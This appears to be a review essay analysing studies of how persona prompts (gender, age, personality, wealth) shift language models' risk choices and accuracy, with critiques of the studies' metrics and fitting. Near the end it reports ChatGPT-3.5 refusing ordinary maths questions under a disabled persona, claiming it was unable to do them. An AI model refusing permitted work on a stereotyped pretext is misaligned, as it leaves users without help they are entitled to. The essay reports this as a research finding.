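Mazyaki and colleagues gave the Holt–Laury task to ten models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Google. They set the context with a sentence before the task and ran each context 35 times. The gender prompts were "In all subsequent answers, you are a man. A male human." and the same text with "woman" and "female". Other prompts made the model an AI assistant, a resident of the USA or Europe, a finance minister, or someone living through a national disaster. Two more told it directly to be either highly cautious or an adventure-seeker who loves to take risks.

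The model saw all ten choices at once and replied with one number, the first choice at which it would take the riskier lottery. A reply of 5 means four safe choices, which is risk-neutral, and a reply of 7 means six safe choices. This format rules out the inconsistent answers that people sometimes give, such as switching to the riskier lottery and then back.

The models differed in how they responded to gender:

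| Model | Effect of the female prompt compared with the male one |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Reasoner | More risk-averse |
| Grok-3 | Leaned towards less risk-averse |
| Llama 3.1 models | Varied |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | Little or no change |

Mazyaki and colleagues show the sizes of these differences in a chart but report no statistical tests. The 35 runs per context show how much a model's answer varies when the prompt stays the same, but not whether "you are female" would have had the same effect as "you are a woman".

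How they describe the Gemini and DeepSeek results shows that judging them depends on what one thinks the model's job is. In the findings, they call the difference a "notable gender bias". In the discussion, they praise the same two models for replicating human risk behavior, particularly its gender differences. Both descriptions fit the data, because a model that is more cautious when prompted to act as a woman resembles the average pattern in much of the economics literature, but it has also inferred a preference from the word "woman" alone.

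GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which ran with minimal reasoning, mostly behaved as risk-neutral choosers. When the researchers asked for an explanation afterwards, GPT said it had compared average payoffs, which favor the riskier lottery from the fifth choice on. A model that does this arithmetic will give the same answer as a man and as a woman. (Its explanation came after the choice, so it may not describe how the model really chose.)

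The prompt's wording could also partly explain why GPT-5's choices did not shift with the persona. The prompt first tells the model that it is a woman, but after the ten choices it asks the model to simulate a decision process "where the AI chooses between Option A and Option B". A model that follows this last instruction closely would ignore the persona. Repeating the test without the words "the AI" would easily show whether the wording matters.

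### A distance without a direction

To measure responsiveness, Mazyaki and colleagues define the manipulability of risk aversion, or MoRA:

MoRA = D(HL_cautious, HL_adventurous)

Each HL is a list of ten numbers, one for each choice in the task, averaged over the 35 runs. If safe choices count as 1 and risky ones as 0, an entry of 0.8 means the model took the safer lottery in 80% of runs. D is the distance between the two lists, so a model that ignores both instructions scores zero. If the distance is Euclidean, D is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

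The trouble is that a distance has no sign. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Safe choices when told to be cautious | Safe choices when told to be adventurous | Euclidean distance | Difference in safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 2.24 | +5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2.24 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Model A does what the user asks and model B does the opposite, but each model's answers differ on five of the ten choices, so both have a distance of √5, or about 2.24. Model C ignores the user and ranks last by distance. For a cautious user, though, B is the worst of the three, because asking it to avoid risk makes it gamble.

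This happened with two of the real models. DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when prompted to avoid risk, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed between contexts. Llama still ranked last on Euclidean distance, below DeepSeek-chat. Mazyaki and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-chat ranks last on an "ordinary distance", presumably one that keeps the sign. They recognize the problem and suggest looking for other metrics. The difference in safe choices, shown in the last column above, would work.

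Llama 3.1 8B's result warrants further caution because 138 of its 450 requests, nearly a third, produced what the researchers list as unwanted answers, while most of the other models had none. The model may have had trouble with the task itself.

A second measure averages a model's choices over four contexts (no context, a human, a man and a woman) and compares the result with the average choices of Holt and Laury's participants. Meta's models came closest, even though one of them was the least responsive model in the study. A model can do well on this measure by making the average human choices for everyone. Averaging over men and women also lets opposite errors cancel. A model that made eight safe choices as a woman and two as a man would average five, close to the human figure of 5.2, despite being badly wrong about both.

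MoRA also measures something different from the gender comparison, because it depends on an explicit instruction about risk, whereas the gender prompts leave the model to infer a risk attitude. Mazyaki and colleagues found all the models highly manipulable except DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.1 8B. The highly manipulable models included the two GPT-5 models that barely reacted to gender, so a model can follow a stated risk attitude without inferring one from gender.

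### Guessing an attitude and acting on it

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can represent individuals when given more than a person's gender. They presented the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. The first version, from March 2025, describes three studies of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

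Liu and colleagues used 400 personas, half male and half female, divided equally among four age groups from 20 to 60. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, wrote them as short biographies. Hassan, for instance, is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes, practices calligraphy and follows the stock market. They first asked each model to classify every person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, without adopting the persona itself.

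In the second study, the model did adopt the persona and divided $10 between a fund that tracks the American stock market and a US government bond. The prompt included both investments' past returns for the full period since 2000, for recessions only, or for non-recession years only.

The third study used prospect theory. The model, again playing a persona, chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts. One gamble pays $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise, so it is worth $130 on average, and the sure amounts range from $200 down to $100. A persona that accepts $125.99 but rejects $112.25 values the gamble somewhere between those amounts. This value, called the certainty equivalent, is below $130, which indicates risk aversion. From many such choices, including some about losses, the researchers estimated α, β and λ for each persona.

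| | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Classified as risk-loving | 44.0% | 4.0% | 66.0% | 4.5% |
| Invested in stocks, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent for gains (α) | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The gender difference is very large in the first study, modest in the second and not significant in the third. Llama classified 189 of the 200 women as risk-averse, but when it answered as those same women, it put about half of the money into stocks. Age shows a similar pattern. Llama classified 54% of people in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties as risk-averse, and it invested an average of $6.51 in stocks when answering as the younger group and $4.31 as the older. In the third study, Liu and colleagues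 found no significant difference by age or gender.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make reasonable decisions in simple tasks but fail to maintain the persona in complex ones. The classification results look less reasonable than that suggests. Liu and colleagues say these results agree with earlier research on people, but the research they cite concerns average differences, which don't imply that nineteen women out of twenty are risk-averse. Matching that research on which group is more cautious is a much weaker result than matching it on the size of the difference.

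The biographies may also differ in more than gender. Qwen wrote a separate life for each person, so the women may have different jobs and hobbies from the men. If the men's biographies mention startups and day trading more often, the models could have been responding to those details rather than to gender. Changing only the gender in each biography would have separated the two explanations.

There may also be a fault in the third study's method. The estimation should compare the certainty equivalent that the model reveals with the one that prospect theory predicts. As printed in the March version, the predicted figure is

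v(x₁)w(p₁) + v(x₂)w(p₂)

where v is the value of a payoff and w is the weight a person gives to its probability. This is the gamble's value, and it needs converting back into dollars before anyone can compare it with a dollar amount. Take a person with an α of 0.88, the usual human benchmark, who doesn't distort probabilities. The example gamble has a value of about 72 for her, which corresponds to a sure $129. A program that followed the printed formula would compare 72 with 129 and reject an α that describes her perfectly. The authors' code may include the missing step, but if it doesn't, the estimates are unreliable and could hide real differences between personas.

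The published version adds a metric called the Risk Disparity Score (RDS), which assesses whether a model's answers show the right level of risk aversion for the persona. The conclusion is still that the models did reasonably well on simple personalized tasks and worse on complex ones. Any such score needs a standard for what is right for each persona. If that standard comes from group averages, a model could improve its score by treating individual women as more alike than they are.

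### Training on the model's own guesses

Liu and colleagues then tried to make the models follow their personas better using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They labeled each persona risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse, using the classification method from the first study, and matched it with one statement that fits the label and one that doesn't. For a risk-seeking persona, the preferred response might be a statement that gambling is thrilling, and the other a statement about usually choosing lower-risk options.

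For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ( b × [ log(π(s⁺|x) / π₀(s⁺|x)) − log(π(s⁻|x) / π₀(s⁻|x)) ] )

x is the persona, s⁺ is the statement that fits it, and s⁻ is the other statement. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a statement, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b sets how strongly the comparison counts. The two models are identical before training, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If b is 1 and training doubles the probability of the fitting statement and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to about 0.22.

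To test the result, the researchers wrote new personas whose attitude to risk is part of the description. Alexandra runs a virtual-reality startup, skydives and invests in cryptocurrencies. Sophia, a venture capitalist, takes bold risks to make gains but is exceptionally careful about losses. Marcus, a poker player, is bold when he is behind and conservative when he is ahead. These are the estimates of λ, which should be low for people who seek risk when facing losses and high for people who avoid it:

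| Persona's attitude | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk for gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Seeks risk for gains, avoids it for losses | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Avoids risk for gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Before training, Llama was slightly less loss-averse when representing people who avoid all risk than when representing people who seek it everywhere. After training, both models ordered the groups correctly for losses, though the differences between groups remained small for OLMo. Attitudes to gains hardly improved. Llama's α changed by less than 0.01 in every group, and after training it was still a little higher for people who avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses (1.215) than for people who seek risk everywhere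 (1.213).

The training did little damage elsewhere. Llama's average on MMLU went from 67.9% to 68.0%, and OLMo's stayed at 61.6%.

The trained Llama is still much less loss-averse than people, however. A λ of 0.74 means that a loss counts for less than an equal gain (leaving the exponents aside), whereas the human benchmark is about 2.25. According to the estimates, even its most cautious personas would accept an even chance of winning or losing $100, a bet that most people turn down. DPO made the model more responsive in the right direction, but the model still doesn't choose much like a cautious person.

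The published version also tests in-context learning, putting examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Its abstract reports that DPO improved the loss-related parameters and mentions no improvement from examples. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares the two approaches more directly by trying to make models follow a chosen utility function. It found that prompts and examples pushed choices in the intended direction, but the shift was unstable and weakened on new lottery questions. Only further training, either with DPO or on the target choices themselves, produced a stable change.

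### Group averages and individual women

The main objection to this view is that a model may take on risk attitudes that the person it represents never expressed, as the training labels illustrate. They came from the same classification method that had put 94.5% of women in Llama's risk-averse group. If Llama learned from its own classifications, nearly every female persona in its training data was paired with a cautious statement as the preferred response. Qwen had invented all of these women and a model had guessed their preferences, so no woman had expressed any of them.

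Nelson (2012), in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, distinguishes between a statistical inference about group averages and a generalization about the individuals in a group. Evidence that women score as more cautious than men on average doesn't support the claim that a particular woman is cautious. Training a model to connect female personas with cautious statements applies the group average to individual women.

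If 60% of women were risk-averse, or 120 out of 200, a model that labeled 189 of them risk-averse would be wrong about at least 69. When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama put $1.22 less of every $10 into stocks than when prompted to answer as a man. An assistant that invested $100,000 in the same proportions would buy about $12,000 less in stocks for a woman than for a man, whether or not she wanted that.

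When nothing else is known about a person, using their group's average is better than ignoring it, but it justifies only a small adjustment. If women made 5.5 safe choices on average and men 5.0, the best guess for an unknown woman would be half a choice higher than for an unknown man. Sorting everyone into three categories and training on them turns that half a choice into the difference between "risk-averse" and "risk-loving".

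### Stated preferences in place of the guess

The better reply is that the assistant can ask the user how she feels about risk, or infer it from her past choices, instead of relying on her gender or age. Responsiveness would still be a merit, but the assistant would be responding to her own preferences. This makes the objection much weaker, because the case for representing people doesn't depend on demographic labels.

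Mazyaki and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Most of their models changed their choices when the prompt stated an attitude to risk, and the GPT-5 models did so while barely reacting to gender, as the reply requires. But stating an attitude can also fail badly, since DeepSeek-chat would have made risky choices for a user who said she was cautious. The study never combined gender and risk attitude in one prompt, so it doesn't show whether a woman who says she loves risk gets the same choices as a man who says so.

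The evidence from Liu and colleagues is more mixed. Alexandra and Sophia are women whose descriptions contradict the stereotype, and after training the models followed descriptions like theirs better, at least for losses. Before training, though, Llama hardly distinguished between people who seek risk and people who avoid it, so stating a preference would have had little effect. The March version gives no separate results for men and women after training, so the same training could have made the models both better at following stated attitudes and more inclined to assume that a woman with no stated attitude is cautious.

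A model can also apply a stated risk attitude to decisions it shouldn't affect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave models explicit risk attitudes, explained with a coin toss, and had them bid in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever their attitude to risk. Bidding less can only lose them an item worth more to them than its price. The risk-averse instruction increased the models' average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and the risk-seeking one led Claude 3.5 Haiku to overbid by 8.40. In a matching procedure where honesty is also the best strategy, the risk-averse instruction roughly quadrupled the error rate. An assistant that is cautious in this way serves a cautious person badly, because it can make her worse off without protecting her from anything.

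More specific descriptions might help. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) builds personas from an attitude to risk-taking and an intention for how to act when a choice is risky, with no demographic label. The researchers tested eight such descriptions, from risk-averse to risk-seeking, on 50 agents each. The agents made 120 choices in a foraging game with predators, and had to learn the chance of an attack from experience. Since the descriptions never mention the game, the experiment tests whether an agent can apply an attitude to a situation its prompt didn't cover, as an assistant would have to.

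The most direct test of the reply would vary gender and stated risk attitude independently. A model would face the same choices on behalf of a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender, each described as cautious, as adventurous or with no stated attitude. If the gender difference disappears once the prompt states an attitude, asking users what they want is enough to answer the objection. If cautious women still get safer choices than equally cautious men, the gender label is overriding part of what the person said.

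## The view that gender and age labels do little by themselves

The two views so far disagree about whether a model should choose differently when given a male or a female persona, but both assume that it does. A third view is that labels like "woman" or "60-year-old" hardly change a model's choices. On this view, training has already given the model a tendency to take or avoid risks, and a bare label is too weak to change it.

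A person's gender or age gives little information about their attitude to risk, so a model that used the label sensibly would adjust its answer only a little. Models can also use arithmetic to choose between lotteries with stated payoffs, which probably explains why GPT-5 barely reacted to gender in the Holt–Laury task. Even fuller descriptions may not overcome a model's default attitude to risk. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4o and o1-mini simulate survey respondents in four cities, the simulated respondents were generally more risk-averse than the real ones, which the researchers attribute to a built-in bias toward caution.

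Most of the evidence for this view concerns gender. The main evidence on age comes from Liu and colleagues, who found no significant difference between age groups in their prospect-theory estimates, but a fault in the fitting may have affected those estimates.

### Joseph and Kelly

The clearest null result comes from Corazzini and colleagues, who tested two open models in economic games. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B played a gambling game, and Google's Gemma-7B played the ultimatum game. Each model played under three conditions, without a persona, as Joseph, and as Kelly. The researchers ran every configuration 100 times, at a setting that lets a model's answers vary.

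In the ultimatum game, Gemma divided pools of 2 to 10 units as the proposer and accepted or rejected offers as the responder. Corazzini and colleagues describe its choices with a standard model of fairness, in which a player's utility is

own payoff − a × (other's payoff − own payoff), if the other player gets more, and

own payoff − g × (own payoff − other's payoff), if not.

The parameter a measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and g measures how much they dislike having more. With no persona, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, and the researchers estimated its a at 0.454 and its g at 0.542. They give human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for a and 0.2 to 0.3 for g, and conclude that Gemma punishes unfairness less than people do and shares more willingly.

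However, the estimate of a doesn't fit Gemma's behavior. With a = 0.454, a responder offered 1 unit out of 10 would get a utility of 1 − 0.454 × (9 − 1), or about −2.6, from accepting and zero from rejecting, so Gemma should have rejected the offer. The offers and acceptances are safer evidence than the estimated parameters.

The results differ very little by gender. Average offers stayed between 46% and 48% of the pool in every pairing of male and female players. Offers varied slightly more when the responder was female, with a standard deviation of 7.7% compared with 6.0%. The lowest offer the responder usually accepted was about 1.52 units for a man and 1.46 for a woman. Offers are whole numbers, so if these figures are averages over the nine pool sizes, a one-unit change at a single pool size would move them by 0.11, nearly twice the gap between the genders. Corazzini and colleagues call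 the effects of gender "modest but significant", but they report no significance tests or standard errors.

In the gambling game, Qwen chose between a sure payoff and a gamble. Some gambles had only gains, some only losses, and some one of each, with amounts from 20 to 200. The paper counts 56 configurations, although its description (seven amounts, each with four probabilities for gains, four for losses and one for mixed gambles) gives 63. These are the estimates:

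| | No persona | Joseph | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for gains (α) | 1.062 | 1.091 | 1.091 |
| Probability weighting, gains | 1.001 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Exponent for losses (β) | 0.932 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Probability weighting, losses | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.542 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A weighting of 1 means that the model takes probabilities at face value. Joseph and Kelly never differ by more than 0.001.

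Corazzini and colleagues conclude that gender matters mainly in social situations, such as bargaining, and not in abstract ones, such as lotteries. Their design can't support that conclusion, because Gemma played only the social game and Qwen only the abstract one. The difference in results could just as well come from the models. Having both models play both games would separate the two explanations.

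### Any persona and which persona

The largest differences in the table are between playing with no persona and playing with either persona. The ultimatum game has the same pattern. Gemma's acceptance threshold was about 1 with no persona and about 1.5 with a gendered one, a change roughly eight times as large as the gap between the man and the woman. Giving the model any human identity may therefore affect its choices even where gender doesn't. One possible reason is that the model answers as a careful assistant when it has no persona, but as a person playing a game when it is given the role of Joseph or Kelly.

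A researcher who compared only Kelly with no persona might attribute the effect to gender, when Joseph would have produced the same one.

How large the effect is in the gambling game is much less certain. The fall in λ from 1.54 to 0.80 looks like a change from mild loss aversion to the opposite, but λ isn't the only parameter that changed. Suppose Qwen faces an even chance of losing $100 or winning some amount x. Leaving aside the weighting of probabilities, it should accept once

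x^α > λ × 100^β

With the no-persona estimates, the right-hand side is about 113, and the gamble becomes acceptable when x exceeds $86. So Qwen is not loss-averse at this stake, even though its λ is above 1. Corazzini and colleagues say that it needs a gain about 1.5 times the loss, but this ignores the exponents. With the estimates for Joseph and Kelly, the right-hand side is 12.7, so a gain of a little over $10 would be enough to accept an equal chance of losing $100, a gamble hardly anyone would take.

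Comparing the two values of λ is also misleading because λ depends on the unit of money when the exponents for gains and losses differ. Measuring the same choices in cents instead of dollars multiplies λ by 100^(α−β), which gives about 2.8 with no persona and 7.7 with either persona. The model would then seem far more loss-averse with a persona than without one.

The estimates for losses may reflect the fitting procedure more than Qwen's behavior. Two separate sets of noisy answers both produced exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700, which look more like starting values or limits in a fitting program than measurements. The fit is also modest for losses and mixed gambles, explaining about 61% of the variation, compared with 87% for gains.

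There may also have been too little data to estimate λ. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* that λ can be estimated only from mixed gambles. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of the gamble and the value of the sure loss equally, so it cancels out. At most seven of Qwen's 63 configurations were mixed, and the paper's total of 56 is what remains if seven are excluded.

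*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* fitted a range of utility functions to the lottery choices of six open models. The best function predicted 94% of choices for one model but only 60% for another, when guessing would get about half right. The paper warns against interpreting a model's fitted parameters before checking that the function predicts its choices.

The estimates for gains are more convincing. They aren't round numbers, the fit is good, and the estimates for Joseph and Kelly are still nearly identical. So the study provides reasonable evidence that one pair of gendered names didn't affect how one model gambled for gains, but almost no evidence about losses.

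### How training sets a default

If labels have little effect because training has already fixed a model's attitude, that attitude should be stable. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five risk tasks, 100 times each. In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. The average bet ranged from nothing, for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, to $9.56, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate investment task, the models kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious when the stakes were 100 times larger.

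These differences are much larger than most gender effects. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to invest $10 while playing women and men, the larger of their two gender gaps was $1.22. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of model seems to matter much more than the persona's gender.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested where the attitudes come from. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model with few built-in safeguards, on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and repeated the risk tasks. They also told the original and trained models to be risk-loving or risk-averse:

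| Task | Original | Trained | Original, told to love risk | Trained, told to love risk | Trained, told to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 | 8.04 | 6.22 | 4.08 |
| Bet, out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 | 8.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice of gamble (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.50 | 2.00 | 5.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share put in a stock fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 | 7.23 | 3.92 | 3.61 |

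Training made the model more cautious on every task. When told to love risk, it rated itself as more willing to take risks, but its choices barely changed and it still bet nothing. If a direct instruction has so little effect on a model's choices, a name and a pronoun are unlikely to change them.

This is good evidence that training can outweigh a prompt, but Ouyang and colleagues tested resistance to instructions only on versions of Mistral, and the version trained only on harmlessness remained easy to steer. It bet $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it. The version trained only on helpfulness rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did (7.02) and put more into stocks (6.92), so not every kind of safety training makes a model more cautious on every task.

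The training may also have damaged the model. Its score on a test of recognizing sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, and it chose the same gamble out of six every time, whatever the instruction. A small model that had lost some of its ability to respond to prompts would produce the same choices as one that had learned to strongly favor safe gambles. Training another copy on 178 unrelated examples would help distinguish these two explanations.

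Ouyang and colleagues also applied the full training to four other models. Across all five, they estimate that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. That estimate is based on thousands of answers, but from only five models. GPT-4o's attitude to risk hardly changed, but its ethics score had little room to rise, and it fell slightly.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that another kind of training makes models easier to steer. The researchers used a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. With neutral prompts, all six models scored in the survey's "average" band. They then gave the models cautious and aggressive prompts, in five wordings each:

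| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

Training Llama to follow instructions nearly tripled the gap between its cautious and aggressive scores. A typical chat model therefore has a default attitude to risk that a plain instruction can easily override. So if a gender label does little, that may be because it doesn't tell the model what to choose, rather than because the default is especially strong.

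### Descriptions of character and goals

Between a bare label and an instruction about risk, there are prompts that describe a person's character. Hartley and colleagues used lists of adjectives, such as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" for someone low in conscientiousness. They concentrated on openness to experience, the personality trait that best predicts risk-taking in people. At four levels of openness, seven models stated the smallest sure amount they would accept in place of each of 56 gambles (or, for gambles expected to lose money, the largest sure loss). The researchers then estimated α, which is higher when a model takes more risk for gains, and correlated it with openness:

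| Model | Correlation of openness with α | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | Yes |

More open people tend to take more risks for gains. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet matched this pattern, while the two Gemini models showed the opposite. Personality prompts that do not mention risk can therefore change a model's choices, but the direction of the change depends on the model.

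GPT-4o's default attitude to risk still limited the change. With no personality prompt, it was close to risk-neutral, and even its most open version never became risk-seeking for gains, although Claude 3 Sonnet did. Changing GPT-4o's conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism had no significant effect on α or β. A detailed persona can therefore leave a model's risk-taking almost unchanged if it describes the wrong trait. *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (Borman et al., 2024) reports more success with a simulated investment task, in which trait-based personas differed in risk appetite much as human research would predict.

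*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, the study of rich and poor gamblers, found a far larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played slot machines on which a winning bet paid double. The chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another, while on a third it started at 40% and rose after each loss. The model played 50 sessions on each machine with each persona, and could stop a session at any point or continue for up to 50 rounds.

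| Persona | Starting money | Stated goal | Average rounds | Self-rated risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 | 63.4 |

This result doesn't clearly refute the idea that social labels do little. The stated goals alone could explain it, since a slot machine is an obvious example of an unnecessary risk. The paper says the difference "emerges cleanly from persona framing alone" and compares it with prospect theory, in which people facing losses seek risk. The round counts include the round in which the model stopped, so an average of 1.1 means the rich persona nearly always quit without betting. It placed only about 16 bets in 150 sessions.

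The paper replies, correctly, that an instruction to take calculated risks doesn't specify such long sessions. But the poor persona judged the odds badly. The 35% machine loses an average of 30 cents of every dollar bet, yet the model rated that machine's fairness at 54 out of 100, compared with 60 for the fair machine. The poor persona's ratings of risk also hardly changed from the first round to the last. It seems that the prompt set the model's behavior and the results of the game did little to change it.

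*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) gives another reason to suspect that the goals affected the results. Six models played slot machines, and prompting them to set a target increased language about chasing losses in all six. However, this evidence comes from a keyword scan, and one of its categories concerned goals, so a prompt about goals would naturally raise the count in that category. To separate wealth from goals in the GPT-4.1 study, a researcher could give each of the three goals to rich, middle-income and poor personas, and add a version with no goal. If the poor persona still played longer when all three had the same goal, the label or the starting balance would explain part of the difference.

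### What a null result can show

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. If a model accepts a gamble about half the time under each persona, 100 answers per persona give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference, so a real ten-point effect could easily go unnoticed. Pooling 56 configurations reduces the margin to about two points if the answers are independent. Corazzini and colleagues therefore had enough answers to rule out all but a small average difference between Joseph and Kelly, but they would have needed to report an interval to show it. That interval would apply only to their wording and two names.

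A test also needs a prompt that should change the answers. If a model answers much the same as Joseph or Kelly but takes more risks when told to love risk, the test can detect the effect of a prompt, and gender has little effect. If the instruction to love risk doesn't change the answers either, as might happen with the fully trained Mistral, the result shows only that the model's answers are hard to change. To measure the effect of having any persona, the researcher would also need a neutral one, such as "You are a person playing this game".

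Averages can also hide effects. Four of the seven correlations that Hartley and colleagues found between openness and α are significant, but the seven average just 0.03 because the positive and negative ones cancel out. A study that pooled the models would have concluded that openness doesn't matter. The same could happen with gender if some models become more cautious when given a female persona and others become less cautious.

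A null result for lotteries also does not carry over to other kinds of risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* trained models on lottery choices and then gave them the DOSPERT survey. The training changed their answers about financial risks much more than their answers about health, ethics or recreation. Zeng and colleagues found a large gender gap using a longer version of that survey, whose questions include no payoffs to calculate with and so leave a model little to base its answers on except the persona.

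## Whether a persona changes what the model knows or only how sure it says it is

Questions with right answers give a model something besides the persona to go on, which is its own knowledge. A persona can then affect calibration by changing the confidence the model states, the number of questions it gets right, or both. Take an invented model on a test of 100 questions:

| | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
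|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| Persona raises confidence | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| Persona lowers accuracy | 75% | 55% | +20 |
| Persona lowers both | 60% | 55% | +5 |

The remedy for a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy depends on its cause. If only confidence has changed, a developer can ask for the rating without the persona, or correct the ratings using questions with known answers. If accuracy has fallen, correcting the ratings would improve calibration but not the answers, so it would be better to have the model answer without the persona and then rewrite the answer in character. If confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount, the gap stays at five points, and a calibration check won't show that the model answers 15 fewer questions correctly with the persona.

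Accuracy barely changed across the demographic personas that Xu and colleagues tested, but other researchers have found much larger changes.

### Accuracy under demographic personas

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 under 19 personas on questions from 24 datasets, in subjects from chemistry to law. The study averaged nine runs for each result, three for each of three wordings, and compared the personas with "a human", which did about as well as no persona. Accuracy was more than 35% lower when the model answered as a physically disabled person or as a religious person. As a religious person, it lost 69% of its accuracy on college chemistry. Accuracy did not drop significantly overall for a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

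Much of the loss in accuracy came from refusals. When given the persona of a physically disabled person, the model sometimes replied that it was unable to do mathematics, and such refusals made up 58% of its errors under that persona. For personas defined by race, gender or politics, the share was below 11%.

Refusals make calibration harder to measure. Suppose a model normally answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but under a persona it refuses 20 and answers 56 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 56% if refusals count as errors and 70% if they don't, so the same confidence ratings could look overconfident or well calibrated. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas using only questions the model had answered under both, and still found large differences. On college mathematics, accuracy was 39% lower with a Trump supporter persona than with an Obama supporter persona.

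The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the effect. One of the three prompts told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that follows this instruction should deliberately miss questions that the person couldn't answer. Assuming that a disabled person can't do algebra is still stereotyping. But a prompt that said only "You are a disabled person" might have a smaller effect. Gupta and colleagues found that one of their wordings produced considerably larger drops than the average of the three.

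They also report that GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected of their four models, showed bias for 42% of personas. They count a persona as biased if accuracy falls significantly on at least one of 24 datasets, which can easily happen by chance. If personas had no effect and each dataset independently had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, about 46% of personas would still count as biased. The true false-positive rate depends on how they compared the confidence intervals, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure is weak evidence by itself. Chance can't explain the ChatGPT-3.5 results for disabled and religious personas, where accuracy fell on more than 80% of the datasets.

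Later models also show changes, though it is less clear that stereotypes cause them. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested three models under 23 personas on tasks that take several steps, such as shopping online, querying a database and playing a card game. The card game produced the largest drops. These are the scores for the six personas defined by race or origin:

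| Model | No persona | Highest-scoring persona | Lowest-scoring persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.2 | 70.9 (Black) | 59.1 (from America) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 77.0 (White) | 45.0 (from Africa) |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 57.9 (Asian) | 37.9 (White) |

The paper calls DeepSeek's fall from 71.2 to 45.0 a 26.2% degradation, but it is a drop of 26.2 points, or 37%. On the database task, no persona in this group changed any model's score by more than 2.7 points.

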